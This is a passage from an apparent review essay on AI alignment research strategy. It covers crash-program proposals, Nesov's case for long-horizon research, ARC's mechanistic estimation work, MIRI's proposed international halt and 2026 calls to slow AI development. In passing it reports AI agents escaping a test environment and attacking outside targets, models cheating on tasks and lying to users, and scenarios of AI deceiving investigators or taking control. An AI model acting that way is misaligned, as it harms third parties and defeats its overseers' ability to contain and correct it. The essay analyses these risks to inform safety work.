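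This approach is closer to OSRD than to the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat describe OSRD as "many moonshots pursued all at once", managed by one agency, whereas no agency manages the projects in *The Launch Sequence*. The Federation of American Scientists, another research group, would rely on existing agencies, and asked the White House and the National Science Foundation to make AI assurance and security official research priorities. That would be easier to arrange than a new OSRD, but Gross and Sampat think OSRD was fast partly because it was new and had little red tape.

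None of these proposals comes close to a full plan. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found the same problem with a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he wrote that its biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that addressed doubts about feasibility and suited the interests of companies and governments.

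### Calls for a race to AGI

Other calls for a Manhattan Project for AI aim to make AGI arrive sooner, which would leave less time for alignment research. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to race to AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital, but thought the Apollo program was a better model because it had involved the whole of society. In March 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a Manhattan Project for superintelligent AI could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

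Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, set out how to make a government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She recommended a separate team for each approach to alignment, since nobody knows which will work. The project would keep measuring how hard alignment was proving to be, and its leaders would be prepared to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they could not do it safely.

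### The money that exists

Funders have so far committed much less than these proposals would need. The Alignment Project, an international fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute, has just over £27 million, or roughly $35 million. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and the institute later announced another £12 million along with the first 60 grants. If those grants used the whole fund, they would average £450,000 each.

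If Hammond's "several billion" means $3 billion, he was asking for more than eighty times the size of the fund. A single $100 million grant, the size Hobbhahn wants, would be nearly three times as large as the fund. The fund is also not growing like a crash program. OSRD's budget increased more than sixfold in its second year, while the UK AI Security Institute's page for *The Alignment Project* says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

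The fund is only part of the world's spending on alignment, which also includes AI companies' spending on their own research. But *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of five large AI developers, and less than 1 percent at one of them.

The Alignment Project shares OSRD's interest in variety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to it, partly to support conceptual work outside the leading companies. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. More money might not quickly produce many more such teams, because a much larger alignment program would have to train many of its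 researchers first. OSRD could enlist thousands of scientists who already knew the relevant physics and chemistry.

### Whether a government program would speed up AI

The most serious objection to these proposals is that a government program could make AI more capable as well as safer, and so bring the deadline closer. Dung and Mai point out that RLHF, an alignment technique, makes models easier to use and is commercially valuable, which is why companies adopted it readily.

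Suppose that alignment researchers have ten years to work and a 5 percent chance of success each year. Their overall chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A crash program that doubled the yearly chance but halved the time, by also speeding up capabilities research, would raise the overall chance only to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. If the program shortened the time by only one year, the overall chance would rise to about 61 percent. The case for a crash program therefore depends on how much it would speed up alignment research and capabilities research, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

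Some supporters see the overlap as an advantage. Rosenblatt claimed that the best alignment research makes AI more capable because it makes it more reliable. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* lists ten recent examples of safety methods that may also improve performance, and compares alignment to solar power, which became far cheaper after decades of investment. If this is right, companies will adopt alignment methods without being forced to. But the worry about speed remains, because a method that makes AI more capable could also shorten the time left to solve the remaining alignment problems.

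The objection applies especially to Hammond's project, because it would train exceptionally powerful models on purpose. He admitted that it might accidentally create a superintelligence, but replied that AGI was coming anyway and that it was better to encounter a dangerous system first in a sealed government facility than in a commercial product. He also argued that if alignment proved as hard as the pessimists believe, the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting down AI development. This is a reasonable answer if the facility can contain the systems built there and the government would act on a warning, but someone who doubts either would have little reason to accept the risk.

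Supporters of the alignment institute also reply that it could slow the companies down by hiring away their researchers with high pay and the freedom to choose their own work. Companies could respond by paying more or hiring other people, so the effect might be small. But even a small slowdown would help, and the institute would not have to build anything more powerful than the companies already have.

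A crash program's purpose could also change. Bush's first condition for any OSRD project was that it would help win the war, and a government that believes it is in a race with China may judge AI research by whether it helps win that race. Rosenblatt started from the commission's call for a race, and wanted one project to give priority to both capabilities and alignment. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests some safeguards, including a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training new models. Congress would have to give the board that power and leave it in place even if a rival seemed to be catching up.

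A fund that only gives research grants avoids most of these dangers, but its researchers have to work with whatever models they can get. Hammond wanted government data centers partly because few people outside the companies could study the largest models without restrictions.

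## The view that long-horizon alignment research keeps its value

Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that an alignment research program that would take people decades may still be worth advancing now. If AI systems will soon be able to continue the research, people could hand the unfinished program to them. Supporters of near-term work and supporters of a crash program, by contrast, both ask what people can finish before the deadline.

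### Nesov's argument

The post is only three paragraphs long, and its argument has four steps:

1. AI systems will become able to do alignment research, at first as assistants and later by themselves.
2. Someone will have to choose what they work on. If people have no research programs to offer them, the choice depends more completely on the AI systems' own judgment.
3. People can direct AI systems along a line of research only as well as they already understand it.
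4. Partial progress on a slow line of research therefore makes it more likely that AI systems will pursue it, and pursue it well, even if the program is hopelessly incomplete when they take it over.

Nesov was thinking particularly of agent foundations and decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He thought interpretability and model monitoring were more likely to be useful soon, so they needed this defense less.

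Nesov's defense of slow research questions the assumption, common in calculations about deadlines, that the payoff lag is fixed. A lag of thirty years is thirty years of human work, which fast AI researchers might do in much less time. Other defenses often appeal to the chance that AI will take longer than expected, but someone who was sure that AI systems would take over research within two years could still accept Nesov's.

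But the speed of AI systems also makes a head start less valuable. If a program needs thirty more years of human research and AI systems work thirty times as fast as people, they would finish it in one year. Three years of human work beforehand would save them a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. So the case for starting now depends mostly on whether, without that earlier work, AI systems would choose the wrong problems or people would be unable to judge the answers.

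One commenter compared alignment with research on aging, where scientists have to follow people for years and AI cannot speed up the data collection. That is a good reason to start a long study of aging early, but mathematicians don't have to wait for data like this.

### What an unfinished program looks like

Logical induction, one of the best-known results in agent foundations, is an example of what people might hand over. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published it in 2016 as part of MIRI's research. They asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove or disprove. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, but no real reasoner knows all the consequences of what it believes. An AI system would face this problem whenever it had to predict the result of a computation too long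 to run, including its own future reasoning.

Garrabrant and his co-authors treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. Each day the reasoner sets prices while a separate process proves more theorems. Traders can use any strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that a computer program can meet this condition. The program simulates more and more traders and sets prices that leave them almost no combined profit.

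Many good properties follow from this one condition. The probabilities settle over time and become consistent with one another. The program also learns to recognize patterns before it can prove them. If a simple procedure generates a list of theorems, the program eventually gives each new theorem a probability close to 1 by the time it appears on the list, even if the proof is too long to find by then. And if no quick strategy can find a pattern in the digits of π, the program will give each possible value of a distant digit a probability of about one in ten until it can calculate the digit.

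None of this is ready for use in an AI system. The program is much too slow for real problems, and its guarantees are about the long run, so they don't show how good its beliefs are on a particular day. The theory also gives no method for checking whether a trained neural network reasons in this way. Finally, it deals with beliefs and largely leaves open how to make decisions. To choose between actions, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took an action that it may be able to prove it won't take, and researchers haven't agreed on how to reason about that.

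A faster algorithm would solve only the first of these problems. The others also need new definitions, and an AI system told only to "make progress on agent foundations" could produce thousands of correct theorems about the wrong definitions. Nesov thinks prior human understanding would help in this situation.

### The replies to Nesov

In reply, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie agreed that some thought about a problem is better than none, but estimated that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He wrote that deep theory takes time away from work on current models or policy. He did not explain how he got the factor of ten. Still, he was right that the title of Nesov's post claims too much. Nesov gives a reason to think that slow research keeps some value, but he does not compare that value with what the same people could achieve by doing other work.

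Even after a tenfold loss in value, long-horizon research could still be the right place for the next researcher. Suppose the benefit of adding a researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. A field with a tenth of the value and a tenth of the people then offers a newcomer the same return as the larger field. Segerie's estimate is a reason to keep long-horizon research small, and the field is already small.

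Segerie also asked how anyone could be confident that agent foundations was heading in the right direction. If it was not, giving it to AI researchers could entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving them less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods and how to verify results. This is a more serious problem for Nesov, because his argument depends on people directing AI systems better than the systems would direct themselves. Another commenter thought the most important things to work out in advance were how to verify an approach and whether it could work at all. Nesov's argument still supports work that makes a problem clearer or rules out bad solutions, but it gives less support to building further on a theory that may be wrong.

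Segerie's last objection was that theorists had a motive to believe the argument, since it supported continuing the work they were already doing. That motive is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it does not affect whether the argument is sound.

Several other commenters doubted that anyone could trust the AI systems that took over the research. One wrote that these systems would be misaligned, and that safety research could not outpace capabilities research from an equal start. If people cannot get honest research out of AI systems before the deadline, both Nesov's argument and Hobbhahn's plan fail. Milder distrust helps Nesov's case, since people who doubt an AI system's judgment have more reason to choose which problems it works on. People can also check a mathematical proof without trusting its source, although they cannot check in the same way whether a definition of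 agency captures what matters.

Nikola Jurkovic focused on what theorists should do if Nesov was right. He pointed out that AI systems will pursue a line of research only if the people directing them want it, and he expected those people to be the leaders of AI companies. He therefore advised theorists to build their credibility and develop a widely accepted account of how their research would help, since nearly all of it could otherwise be wasted. He also expected a period when AI systems could carry out research but not manage it, and companies would look for human experts with recognized credentials to supervise them. He recommended putting off projects that need a lot of engineering until AI greatly reduces the work involved, though he noted that such projects might be especially useful for winning over company leaders.

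John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, replied to Jurkovic that company leaders would hardly matter. He argued that no company stays ahead for long and that outsiders need only one leading company to sell access to its models. He advised researchers to learn how to use AI systems productively. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control most of the computing power. He expected them to keep more of it for themselves if AI systems start to automate research, and independent researchers to fall behind. Wentworth doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

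Thane Ruthenis suggested that companies might stop selling their best models if the models became too useful for cyberattacks, or if the companies could earn more by using them to start their own businesses. Companies might also sell only to large customers they had vetted. He added that if progress sped up, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable.

There have been some signs of this since. BetaKit's October 2026 article *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* mentioned reports that some companies were restricting access to certain models outside the United States. Wentworth could still be right that theorists need relatively little computing power. But Nesov's argument only works if someone with access to capable models cares about the research, so theorists who follow Jurkovic's advice have a better chance of seeing their work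 continued.

### Manheim's defense of mathematical research

David Manheim strongly agreed with Nesov, but he had already defended mathematical research on AI safety for reasons that don't depend on AIs doing the research. One reason was that it helps near-term work. Machine learning researchers now study many problems that theorists identified years earlier, and theorists' arguments have shaped policy discussions inside AI companies. For example, theorists predicted early on that models would learn to recognize tests. That prediction did not require much mathematics, though, so it is better evidence for the value of thinking ahead than for the value of proving theorems.

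Manheim also distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks human oversight, regulation and limits on use might keep AGI in check for a decade or two, but would not be enough for superintelligence. Methods that work on AGI might also fail on superintelligence. If he is right, theorists have until superintelligence arrives to finish their work.

Suppose again that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. If AGI is the deadline, a result fifteen years away keeps about 21 percent of its value. If the deadline comes ten years after AGI, the same result keeps about 59 percent. A long gap would matter a lot, but many people with short timelines expect AI systems to speed up AI research, which would make the gap much shorter.

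His third reason was that researchers are not interchangeable and that, when he wrote, AI safety was not short of funds for work on language models. This partly answers Segerie's point about wasted hours.

Manheim supported the same research as Nesov but was less hopeful that AI would help with it. He expected AI systems that could do mathematical safety research to be at least as useful for making AI more capable, and thought their arrival would be a net loss for safety.

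### The Alignment Research Center's backup plan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does mathematical research on neural networks. Its founder, Paul Christiano, helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and was later head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He expects very capable AI soon. In a November 2026 lecture, he said he saw a high risk of AI systems taking control from people within three years. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) explains why he nevertheless went back to lead a theoretical program that would probably fail.

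He sees ARC's work as a backup. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods stop working before AI is broadly superhuman. Most current research tries to influence how models generalize from training, prevent harmful behavior, or detect misalignment. Methods within the first two groups are likely to fail together, and detection is of limited use if nobody knows how to fix the problem. If existing methods failed, people would need a new one, and he thinks they could probably delay uncontrollable AI by months or years to find it, but not by decades.

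Christiano also considered whether people could wait and let AI systems develop the new method. He expects AI to help, but thinks its conceptual work may be "slop" that looks good without being right. AI systems working in parallel could make only limited progress in a short time, and people would need time to understand and trust the results. Meanwhile, more immediate dangers would take up most people's attention. These are better reasons for starting early than the amount of work saved, and they apply to Nesov's argument too.

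ARC wants to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train it to avoid the bad outcomes. Christiano describes this as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. Training finds complicated behavior automatically, so ARC hopes that a similar process could find the explanations. Christiano gives the second bet less than an even chance.

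The program became more concrete with ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which describes a new goal of predicting a network's outputs better than researchers can by running it on random examples. ARC calls its estimates "mechanistic", meaning roughly that they never rely on the assumption that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior.

Michael Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, uses prime numbers to explain the difference between ordinary sampling and mechanistic estimation. Each whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average score of all the numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion). Suppose we check 1,000 of them and find 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, a total of +40. Ordinary sampling gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers have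 about the same average. Winer's mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the two cases are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The expected total for the unchecked numbers is then zero, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The mechanistic estimate is better in this case, because mathematicians have proved that the average approaches zero as the range grows. Winer acknowledges that such an estimate could be terrible if its starting assumptions were wrong.

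The difference matters for safety because a model that behaves well in every test might behave badly in a rare situation that no test included.

ARC's clearest result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which was partly funded by the UK's Alignment Project. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through the network. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, an approximate description of the network's activity. This description consists of averages, the relationships between pairs of units and, for more precision, higher-order statistics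 called cumulants.

For a network with n units in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs time proportional to only n/ε², if the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, their best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better when it had four. When it had eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

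Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, which are closer to ARC's purpose. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. Using a similar amount of computation, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 percent. If someone could do this for a real model, they could estimate the chance of a catastrophic action that had never appeared in testing, and train the model to make that action less likely.

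The algorithm has good guarantees only for untrained networks, but real models are trained, and training gives them structure that random networks lack. When the researchers used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Christiano wrote in a reply to readers of *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, a set of tiny models. One of those models has 432 parameters, while the largest AI models have trillions.

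Winer is similarly frank about the gaps in ARC's work. ARC plans to watch a model's training and record new structure as it forms, because the workings of a finished network could be too well hidden for anyone to recover. But ARC had no interesting example of this that it fully understood, and Winer wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC had spent very little time on how to handle real-world data. It had also neglected the question of what behavior to train for, and Winer did not expect to be able to test any answers for years.

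One reader of *Returning to ARC* thought this last gap was fatal, because whether an action is aligned depends on what people wanted and on the circumstances, and no analysis of a network's computations could supply those facts. Christiano's approach is to have an estimator give the probability that something would look horribly wrong to people who investigated an incident. If an estimator could do this, that probability should jump when a model begins trying to take over. He admitted that a model might also deceive the investigators, and that ARC would still have philosophical work to do on that problem.

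Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of a takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent, a reduction of one fiftieth. If all of that reduction came from the 10 percent chance of full success, ARC's work would have to remove a fifth of the risk in the cases where it succeeded. These are his guesses about his own organization, and he presents the project as a gamble. He also expects that if ARC is going to fail, there is a good chance it will find out within six to twelve months, which is sooner than most long-horizon programs could.

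He acknowledges that one of the main arguments against joining ARC is that existing methods could probably work if developers pushed them much harder. He thinks the large majority of alignment research should go into understanding how current systems learn, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods. His case therefore supports a few long-horizon projects, chosen for what they would add if everything else failed.

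His public estimates have not become more optimistic since. In October he told BetaKit and other reporters that ARC's chance of success was closer to 10 percent than 50 percent, and he doubted he would be doing any relevant research in five to ten years unless politics slowed AI down. The following month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarized Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out a solution themselves.

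ARC is already preparing to use AI researchers. It wants to hire someone who will automate as much of its research as possible and secure access to models and computing power. Some of its work should be easy to hand over. Winer writes that ARC can give outside academics separate estimation problems, such as extending the MLP result to other kinds of network, because it knows what a good answer would look like. It cannot yet do the same with its questions about real-world data, which require too much background. The question of what to align a model to is even harder to hand over, since few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem well enough to work on it. AI researchers would probably need the same preparation, and this is the part of Nesov's argument that ARC's experience supports best.

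## The view that the deadline itself should be moved

Christiano's plan for ARC relies on people being able to delay AI after existing alignment methods fail. Others want to arrange a delay before anything fails. They argue that if good alignment research needs more time than is left, governments and companies should slow AI development until the research catches up.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

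MIRI used to be the main organization working on agent foundations. Its founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this was wrong, and MIRI switched to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the engineering-heavy work had "largely failed".

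In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He thought researchers understood far less than they needed to, and that most of the field was avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. GPT-4 and its predecessor had also impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. But in an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI researchers' median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, which is not an extremely short timeline. Their pessimism came at least as much from how hard they thought alignment was as from how soon they expected AGI.

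MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If they refused, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. Bourgon thought this plan was unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other he knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the aim as braking "for a very long time", until the world found a realistic path forward. MIRI continued some technical research, but doubted it would succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

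Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should use that time first to find ways to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the change of priorities. She thought MIRI could contribute more in the medium to long term through research, including technical work on safety standards that regulators could use. She also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

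One reader of the update thought MIRI had given up on research too early. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists likewise spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein published special relativity. The reader thought someone might solve alignment within ten years and wanted more people to try their own approaches. This is a good reason to doubt that research is doomed. But nobody can schedule a discovery like Einstein's, and a longer deadline would give researchers more chances to make one.

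### The agreement MIRI's researchers proposed

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team described what a halt would involve. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, expected most other countries to join, and suggested sanctions for those that needed stronger persuasion.

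The coalition would limit the total number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model:

- Below 10^22, developers would need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Above 10^24, the coalition would ban training altogether.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the upper limit. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track AI chips and require owners to keep any group of more than 16 top chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. It would also ban research on better algorithms that could lead to superintelligence, since developers could otherwise keep making AI more capable without larger training runs. People could keep using existing models.

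Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as it takes to solve the critical problems of alignment, "potentially decades". By their account, nobody can reliably explain why a model made a particular choice, predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations or give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed to stop their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. Under the agreement, researchers could work on these problems with existing models or with theory, but could not train much larger models. The halt would therefore suit mathematical work better than research that depends on observing the next generation of models.

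The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would also leave people to do most of the work, because it would stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. Nesov's defense of long-horizon research relies on AI systems to finish that research. The agreement would instead restore the conditions that the patient model assumes, in which a result that takes thirty years is still useful when it arrives.

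They acknowledge that the agreement would give up benefits from better AI, end the United States' lead, impose losses on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it did not exist.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They specified no length of delay, and they called for research on how to slow down rather than on alignment.

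The Institute for Progress (IFP) complained that "pacing" was vague and that the letter did not justify its claims. Under the narrower version it suggested, the government would identify the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety research or into new uses for existing AI. IFP thinks AI could still improve much faster under this policy than it does today. Alignment researchers might then gain more resources but few extra years.

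Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more time more directly that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also escaped their test environment and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

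Amodei thought that a pause in 2023, when a well-known open letter called for one, would have made little sense because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to use the extra time to run AI companies more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability, and test models.

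This is mostly the near-term research that Nanda and Hobbhahn favor. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a good argument for delaying experiments until there is something worth experimenting on, but it does not apply to theory. An extra year would have been as useful to agent foundations researchers in 2023 as it would be now.

He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

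Christiano gave his Hinton Lectures in Toronto two months later. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow by itself in the next four years.

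*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an interview in which Christiano explained his urgency. Christiano saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He also thought that if a company built a dangerous model and then held it back, there was a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods behind it. A long pause will not hold without security work, so that work has to come first. By Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for their most capable models until both security and alignment are ready for it to continue. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the security and alignment work went.

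### The case against slowing down

The most common objection, which Amodei himself makes, is that China would not slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also said he believed that people could build AI safely, and he pointed to its benefits. In his September essay, he described his father's death from a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later.

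Amodei wants the United States to slow down without losing its lead, and supports restrictions on chip exports to China and better protection against theft. IFP also proposes extending the American lead to gain time. But a country that insists on staying ahead can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

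Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that China is a manageable problem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Anyone who would want one objects only to a pause that China does not join, and could support the agreement that MIRI's researchers proposed. Otherwise, they would need to argue that the benefits of AI justify the risk, or that the risk is small.

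There is little sign so far of the cooperation such a pause would need. President Trump rejected Amodei's call and said "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to slow China's AI development and preserve American dominance. American senators disagreed about China at the hearing where Kokotajlo testified. According to an account Mowshowitz reprinted, one argued that the Chinese government would face the same problems and would never let AI systems run wild. Another said China was not concerned with human life.

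Company leaders are divided too. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would do little to move the deadline if the danger starts inside the companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on models that OpenAI had not released.

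A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. She calls the decision admirable but notes that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

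Voters may eventually change what is politically possible. Mowshowitz cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But in other polling he cites, AI ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise.

### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how long the research takes. Suppose again that the deadline has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and that governments put off the whole danger by two years. A result five years away then has a 73 percent chance of arriving in time, up from 59 percent. For a result thirty years away, the chance rises from about 4 percent to 5 percent. Both chances grow by the same proportion, but the five-year project gains 14 percentage points and the thirty-year project only about one. Two years would therefore greatly help interpretability or tests for scheming,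 but would make little difference to a theory of agency that needs decades.

Amodei and his critics disagree about what kind of research is needed for safety. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland wrote that "many years of slowdown" would be necessary to make the risk very small. He does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence.

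The specific measures Amodei has proposed would delay the deadline by much less than a year. He suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and rest on assumptions that favor a longer delay: that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

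Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days on its own, as an experiment. If it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would gain 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

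Even a long pause could end before researchers had finished, or even started, the work it was meant to allow. Amodei asked what anyone would have done with the extra time in 2023. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during a pause, they could also catch up quickly once it ended, which would undo some of the delay.

Preparation matters most for the shortest pauses. A writer using the name CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to build the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead over competitors to do alignment research (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Researchers could not do much in that time unless they already had experiments ready to run.

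Long-horizon research needs a delay that governments will keep renewing. Suppose the deadline is three years away and a research program needs thirty. Governments would have to agree to a two-year pause and then renew it 13 times. If each renewal had a 90 percent chance of success, the chance that all 13 would succeed would be about 25 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance, it would be about 5 percent. Scher and colleagues avoid repeated renewals by proposing a halt that lasts until researchers solve the problem, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to support it for decades.

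A short pause can gain more time than it lasts if it leads to a longer one. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Christiano's call to improve security first has a similar purpose, since better security would make a later pause easier to maintain.

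Governments would also have to decide when to end a long halt. MIRI acknowledged in its 2024 update that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume. Soares preferred research on human intelligence partly because he thought its risks were lower and its success would be easier to recognize.

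## How long research takes to pay off, set against forecasts of AI's arrival

Whether a crash program, a two-year pause or slow work on a mathematical theory would help depends on how long research takes to become useful and how long is left before transformative AI arrives. Economists and medical researchers have measured the delay between research and its use in other fields. Forecasters' estimates of when transformative AI will arrive differ by decades.

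### Academic science and productivity

Adams (1990), in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, used counts of scientific papers to estimate how long academic research takes to raise productivity in manufacturing industries. Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, reused his counts and explained that they cover the papers published worldwide each year in each field, usually from early in the twentieth century until 1983. Adams added these counts up into a stock of knowledge for each field, under various assumptions about how fast old papers go out of date.

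Industries draw on different sciences, so Adams and Sveikauskas weighted each field by the number of its scientists that an industry employed. They calculated an industry's knowledge in year t as the sum, over all fields j, of

R_j(t − D) × N_j(t − L),

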